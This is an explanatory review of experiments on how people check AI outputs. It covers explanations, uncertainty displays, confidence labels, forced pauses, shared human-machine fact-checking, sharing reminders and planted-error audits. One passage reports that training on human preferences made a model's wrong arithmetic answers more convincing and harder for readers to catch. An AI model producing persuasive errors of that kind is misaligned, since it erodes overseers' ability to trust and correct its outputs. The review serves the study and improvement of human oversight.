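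For the rest of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers, which agreed moderately well with the students. Justifications raised the models' accuracy from 55% to 85% when the models had to answer immediately, but models that could reason first reached 85% without justifications. Justifications may therefore mainly help readers who would otherwise put in little thought.

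Among seven models, the most accurate ones tended to give justifications with some of the lowest verifiability scores. Training can also make errors harder to spot. After one small model learned to imitate answers that people prefer, readers caught 60% of its hardest-to-spot errors in school arithmetic, down from 72%. The researchers suspect that this training made wrong answers sound more convincing.

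Rewriting justifications in a different style, or adding words that expressed the model's confidence, didn't help readers either. The two methods that helped both added information. For mathematics, the model compared its answer with other attempts at the same problem and mentioned inconsistencies. For factual questions, it rewrote its justification using the results of an outside fact-check. The second method is of limited use on its own, because someone has to do the fact-check first.

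### Showing how uncertain an answer is

A display of uncertainty could save people effort by directing them to the claims most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three uncertainty displays with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed chatbot answers, four of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open the chatbot's links or search Google, and the researchers logged both.

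| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the chatbot | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display clearly improved accuracy or changed how long people took. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers. Highlighted words made people agree with the chatbot more often, both when it was right (89% compared with 83%) and when it was wrong (57% compared with 52%). Perhaps people took the words that weren't highlighted to be more reliable than they were.

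People who saw a score for each reasoning step also checked less. They clicked on 32 links per 100 questions, compared with 56 in the group that saw no uncertainty, and made 25 searches compared with 34. (The paper treats these figures as shares of questions, but one of its error ranges goes above 100%, so they may be counts of clicks.)

The searches people skipped were mostly unnecessary. Searches fell from 27 to 15 per 100 questions when the chatbot was right but hardly changed when it was wrong (33 and 32). But link clicks fell from 85 to 37 per 100 questions when the chatbot was wrong. Accuracy still held up, perhaps because the scores replaced some of the checking or because the links were little help on such hard questions.

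The scores were also overconfident. They came from GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and Villavicencio and colleagues kept them that way on purpose because real products have the same problem. A display based on more accurate scores could do better. The three displays also looked different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

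Simpler labels have small effects too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots included a factuality indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or icons for the sources. The indicators only slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was.

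Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The label therefore influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct, even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of correctness. One of the wrong answers recommended starting a blood pressure drug at five times the usual dose.

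Participants couldn't open a source or search the web, so the experiment measured their impressions, not whether they checked. But interviews with eight chatbot users suggest how a confidence label could discourage checking. One user took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer ("I know, okay, you double-checked"). Others thought confidence meant the chance that the answer was right, or the share of it that came from a source.

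### Making people stop before they accept an answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI advised them, identifying the right ingredient 75% of the time.

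Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forced pauses worked about equally well, so the researchers analysed them together.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
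| Found the ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pauses more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the gain on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, which implies that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The pauses seem to have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad.

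A pause is therefore most useful when following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. A pause is also less useful when the advice is rarely wrong. If only 5% of the advice had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the pause would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points.

People also rated the system as more complex when it forced them to pause (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They liked and trusted it slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Someone who consults an AI 100 times a day would spend 50 minutes waiting if each pause lasted 30 seconds. A company could instead ask people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, since the other two pauses worked about as well. This takes extra time only if people wouldn't have thought about the question anyway.

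Forced pauses may help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work were more likely to get the whole task right with a pause (11%) than without one (2%). For other people, the difference was smaller (6% compared with 3%) and could be due to chance. But both groups did much better with a pause at the first step, finding the ingredient to replace.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, adapted cognitive forcing to longer AI outputs. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before making a final judgement, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to say how the result would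 change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel more demanding. Combining it with "what if" questions was no better and may have been worse. But people rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking users could pick the less effective one.

Uneven dropout makes this result less certain. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group without an exercise and only 45 in the group that identified assumptions. If these groups started out the same size, at least a quarter of the people asked to identify assumptions left, and those who stayed may have been more patient. Tedium can't fully explain the dropout, though, because 59 people finished in the group that did both exercises.

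Another way to make people pause is to show them the evidence before the answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for food scientists. Some of the six researchers who tried it traced errors back to faulty evidence, but the study had no comparison group. Users also had no way to notice when the retrieved evidence left out a fact they didn't already know, which is a limit of any design that relies on such evidence.

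### Sharing the check with a machine

Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, does nearly all the checking. An automated checker can also handle only the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed.

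The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right about only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on this full set of sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

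They then tested whether the AI could help people judge these difficult sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of its work. Average accuracy clearly rose only in the group that saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people in this group were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

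People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, scoring about 85%. But they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The experiment by Irons and colleagues showed a similar pattern, in which readers made their own decision when they saw excerpts but relied on the AI's when they saw explanations.

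Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with the quotations and a majority vote. The human judgements corrected about 69 of the AI's wrong verdicts. If five people judged each of the 280 sentences at the recorded rate of about 15 an hour, the judging took some 95 hours, or well over an hour per correction. That is a lot of time for routine text but may be worth it for a medical leaflet.

The arrangement also misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. Of the AI's roughly 236 wrong verdicts, about 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. No person saw those sentences, so people couldn't have caught the errors even with better help.

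In a later round, after more practice, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult ones, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tests a design only on beginners may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

### Reminders before people forward something

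Most of these designs apply when someone reads an output, but a product could also remind people to check an output before they forward it. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 52.2% said they double-check that AI information is accurate before sharing it. A reminder might get people to check more often.

Psychologists have tested such reminders on news headlines. In a typical experiment, people rate the accuracy of one headline and then say which others they would share. Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022). The reminders reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10%, for example from 30 headlines to 27.

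Critics question whether even this small effect is reliable. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (*How accurate are accuracy-nudge interventions?*, 2021) repeated one of the experiments. They found no effect among the first 701 participants and a small one after increasing the sample to 1,583. A small effect is easy to miss in a sample of 701, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

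If a reminder worked as well on wrong AI outputs as on false headlines, and equally well at every hand-off, three reminders in a row would stop about 27 of 100 errors. Reminders would probably stop fewer wrong market figures, because they help people use doubts they already have. A false headline often looks suspicious, but people have no reason to doubt a plausible number unless they open the source. These experiments used headlines, not AI outputs, and mostly measured what people said they would share.

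### Fewer decisions and planted errors

Someone who approves 100 commands in 15 minutes spends an average of nine seconds on each. If the agent presents one plan, they can spend all 15 minutes on it. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

Approving a plan can expose a misunderstanding before the agent does any work, but not a mistake the agent makes later while carrying out a good plan. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on how people review AI plans by making every draft follow its plan, including the plan's errors. Everyone in the experiment reviewed a plan, so it can't show whether one large decision works better than many small ones. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same agent and the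 same planted errors, and asking one group to approve the plan and the other to approve every step.

Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they noticed. The practice makes sense because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1% of them.

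A company could likewise mix five outputs with known errors into every 95 real AI outputs, and tell reviewers afterwards which errors they had missed. If 1% of the real outputs were wrong, reviewers would then see errors about six times as often. The company would also learn what share of the planted errors reviewers catch. The software would have to remove every planted error, whatever the reviewer decided, to keep it out of the company's work.

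Feedback may matter as much as the planted errors, since it helped students resist a misleading adviser in experiments by Jones and colleagues. But people who expect more errors may also reject more correct outputs, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors.

Anthropic, Ghosh and colleagues, and others have planted errors in AI outputs to measure how many of the errors people catch. None of the experiments described here tested whether regularly planting errors helps reviewers catch more real ones.
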